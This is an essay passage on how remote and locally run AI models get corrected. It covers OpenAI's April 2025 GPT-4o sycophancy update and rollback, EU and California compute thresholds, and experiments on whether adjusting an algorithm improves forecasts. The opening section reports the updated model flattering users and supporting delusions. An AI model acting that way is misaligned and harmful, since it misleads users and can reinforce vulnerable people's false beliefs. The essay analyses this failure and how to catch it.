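A provider's control over its model means that one mistake can reach all of its users. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

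Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But its scores on standard tests were good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested specifically for flattery. The company overruled the testers and launched the update.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT then praised almost any idea and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), even supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025)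 reports that free users got the old version back before paying users did, and that OpenAI had 500 million active users at the time. Not all of them will have used ChatGPT during those days.

Correcting the same fault in a downloaded model would have taken far longer. Every owner would have had to learn of the problem, agree that it was one, and install a replacement, and many would never have heard about it. But owners who had never installed the update would not have had the fault. ChatGPT's users could not decline the update. OpenAI hadn't announced it because the company expected the change to be subtle, so users had to work out from the answers that anything was different.

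The episode also shows that a provider with many users can still miss a fault. Users' ratings probably helped cause this one, and the faulty model looked like an improvement in a trial with a small group of users. People who enjoy a model's praise have little reason to report it. The testers who had doubts were paid to look for problems, and the public complaints came from people who objected strongly enough to write about it.

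The repair was quick because OpenAI agreed that flattery was a fault and still had the earlier version. Users who disagree with a provider about what counts as a fault can complain or leave, but they can't repair the model themselves.

### How the law singles out large models

Legislators have scrutinized the largest models most closely. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must test it for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so its duties depend on the size of the company as well as the model.

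A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, a sixteenth of the European threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. Because the threshold applies to training, it covers a very large open-weight model even if users run it on their own servers.

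These thresholds are practical because only a few companies can afford to train such models, so regulators can keep track of them. The largest models also tend to be the most capable. But training computation is a poor guide to how much harm a particular use could do. A small model that leaves out a patient's allergies can do more harm than a huge one is likely to do by writing birthday poems. The AI Act partly addresses this with separate rules for high-risk uses, which apply regardless of the model's size. Lee and colleagues argue that rules should consider where and how people use a model as well as the scale of its training.

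The law is less clear about what should happen when a provider changes a model after release. According to Abraham and Bucknall, current frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining which changes require disclosure or new tests. They propose three triggers: changes in what the model can do, changes in how it behaves, and changes to the system's components. The second would have covered the update that made GPT-4o more flattering only if someone had measured flattery before and after it. The third would have been easier to apply, because OpenAI knew that it had retrained the model.

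### Does being able to adjust a system lead people to correct it?

A local system gives its owner more control, but the owner still has to use that control well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested how much people value being able to change an algorithm's output. Participants predicted American high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student, and earned more money for more accurate forecasts. They could rely on a statistical model, and the researchers told them that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

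In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated a test in which participants chose, before making 20 forecasts, whether to use a model or rely entirely on themselves. Some could use the model only as it was, while others could adjust its forecasts within a limit. In the repeated test, the forecasts were of how many bicycles people would hire in an hour.

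| Experiment | What people could change | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first (288 people) | Nothing | 32% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| | Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second (816 people) | Nothing | 47% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
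| | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Bohlen and colleagues (280 people) | Nothing | 51% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 50 bicycles | 74% |

(Each experiment's total includes everyone who took part. In the first and last, some people could change the forecasts freely and did not have to make this choice.)

One reading is that people know the model makes mistakes and are willing to use it if they can correct forecasts that look wrong. The other is that control mainly makes people more willing to accept a system, because they feel better about one they can influence, whether or not their influence improves it.

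The second experiment favours acceptance. Adjusting a forecast by up to two percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5, yet the option to do so attracted almost as many people as the option to adjust it by up to 10. People with the two-percentile limit changed forecasts by an average of only 1.33 percentiles.

A third experiment, with 818 people, supports the same conclusion. After a round of 10 forecasts, participants chose how to make the next 10. Among those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it with no adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. The first group also thought more highly of the model relative to themselves.

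Their adjustments did not clearly improve the forecasts. In the second round, people who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.90, compared with 18.20 for those who used them unchanged (p = 0.33). The average error was 20.25 for people who could change the forecasts freely and 24.50 for those who ignored the model. People chose their own method in this round, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the first round, when the researchers assigned methods at random, people who could change the forecasts freely also did worse than the unaltered model (p = 0.021).

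Accepting a model can still be useful if the model is accurate. People who could adjust this one made smaller errors overall because more of them used it and it was more accurate than most participants. With a worse model, the same willingness to use it would have increased their errors.

Bohlen and colleagues see some evidence of real correction in their experiment. Of the 68 people who forecast better than the model, 67 had been able to see its predictions. But about 165 people could both see and change those predictions, so only about 41% of them beat the model. A small random change to a forecast is about as likely to improve it as to worsen it, so nearly half might have beaten the model by luck. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference to whether they chose it (64% compared with 60%).

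*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found a more worrying pattern among 292 people doing the same maths-test task. Participants chose between advice from an algorithm and equally accurate advice from another person. They picked the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice as given, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But they were less likely to adjust the advice when it was badly wrong than when it was nearly right, and their adjustments reduced accuracy overall. They also felt more confident in the forecasts they submitted.

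These participants knew only the facts about the students that the model had already used, so they had little basis for spotting its worst mistakes. People with better information can do better. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites case studies in which managers identified and corrected poor statistical forecasts, and notes that people are often good at avoiding the worst of several models. Dietvorst and colleagues also accept that large adjustments can help when a forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks. A nurse who remembers a penicillin allergy that is missing from the model's data has such information whether the model runs locally or remotely.

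None of these experiments involved a language model or compared local and remote systems. Someone who runs a model at home can change far more than a forecast, and may have put a lot of work into setting it up. If control has the same effect on home users, they will think better of the model but may not catch more of its mistakes.

### What users, providers and public bodies can do

For most users, a remote system is easier to correct when the fault is in the model itself, because they only have to report it. However, they have less say over when it is repaired, and they can't refuse a bad update. A local system suits people who need a model to stay the same, such as researchers, or who have someone able to maintain it. Users of either system could keep 50 questions with known answers and ask them again whenever the model might have changed. If a fault affects one answer in 20, this test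 has a 92% chance of revealing it. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 5%, so a clinic, for example, would still need to check its letters against its records.

Providers of remote models can make their power over the model easier to accept by announcing changes and keeping earlier versions available. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to hold back a release if the model's behaviour had problems. Developers of open-weight models have more reason to test before release, since they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. They could offer the model as a remote service for a few months and fix the problems users find before releasing it for download.

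Public bodies can reach a handful of large providers much more easily than millions of laptops. They could require those providers to disclose changes and let outsiders confirm which version is running. A regulator cannot order a repair to every copy of a downloaded model, but it can require a hospital to test any system, of any size, that it uses on patients. It could also collect reports of faults in open-weight models and warn the organisations that run them, much as medicines regulators do with side effects. The clinic that would take two years to notice the missing allergies might then hear about the problem from another clinic.
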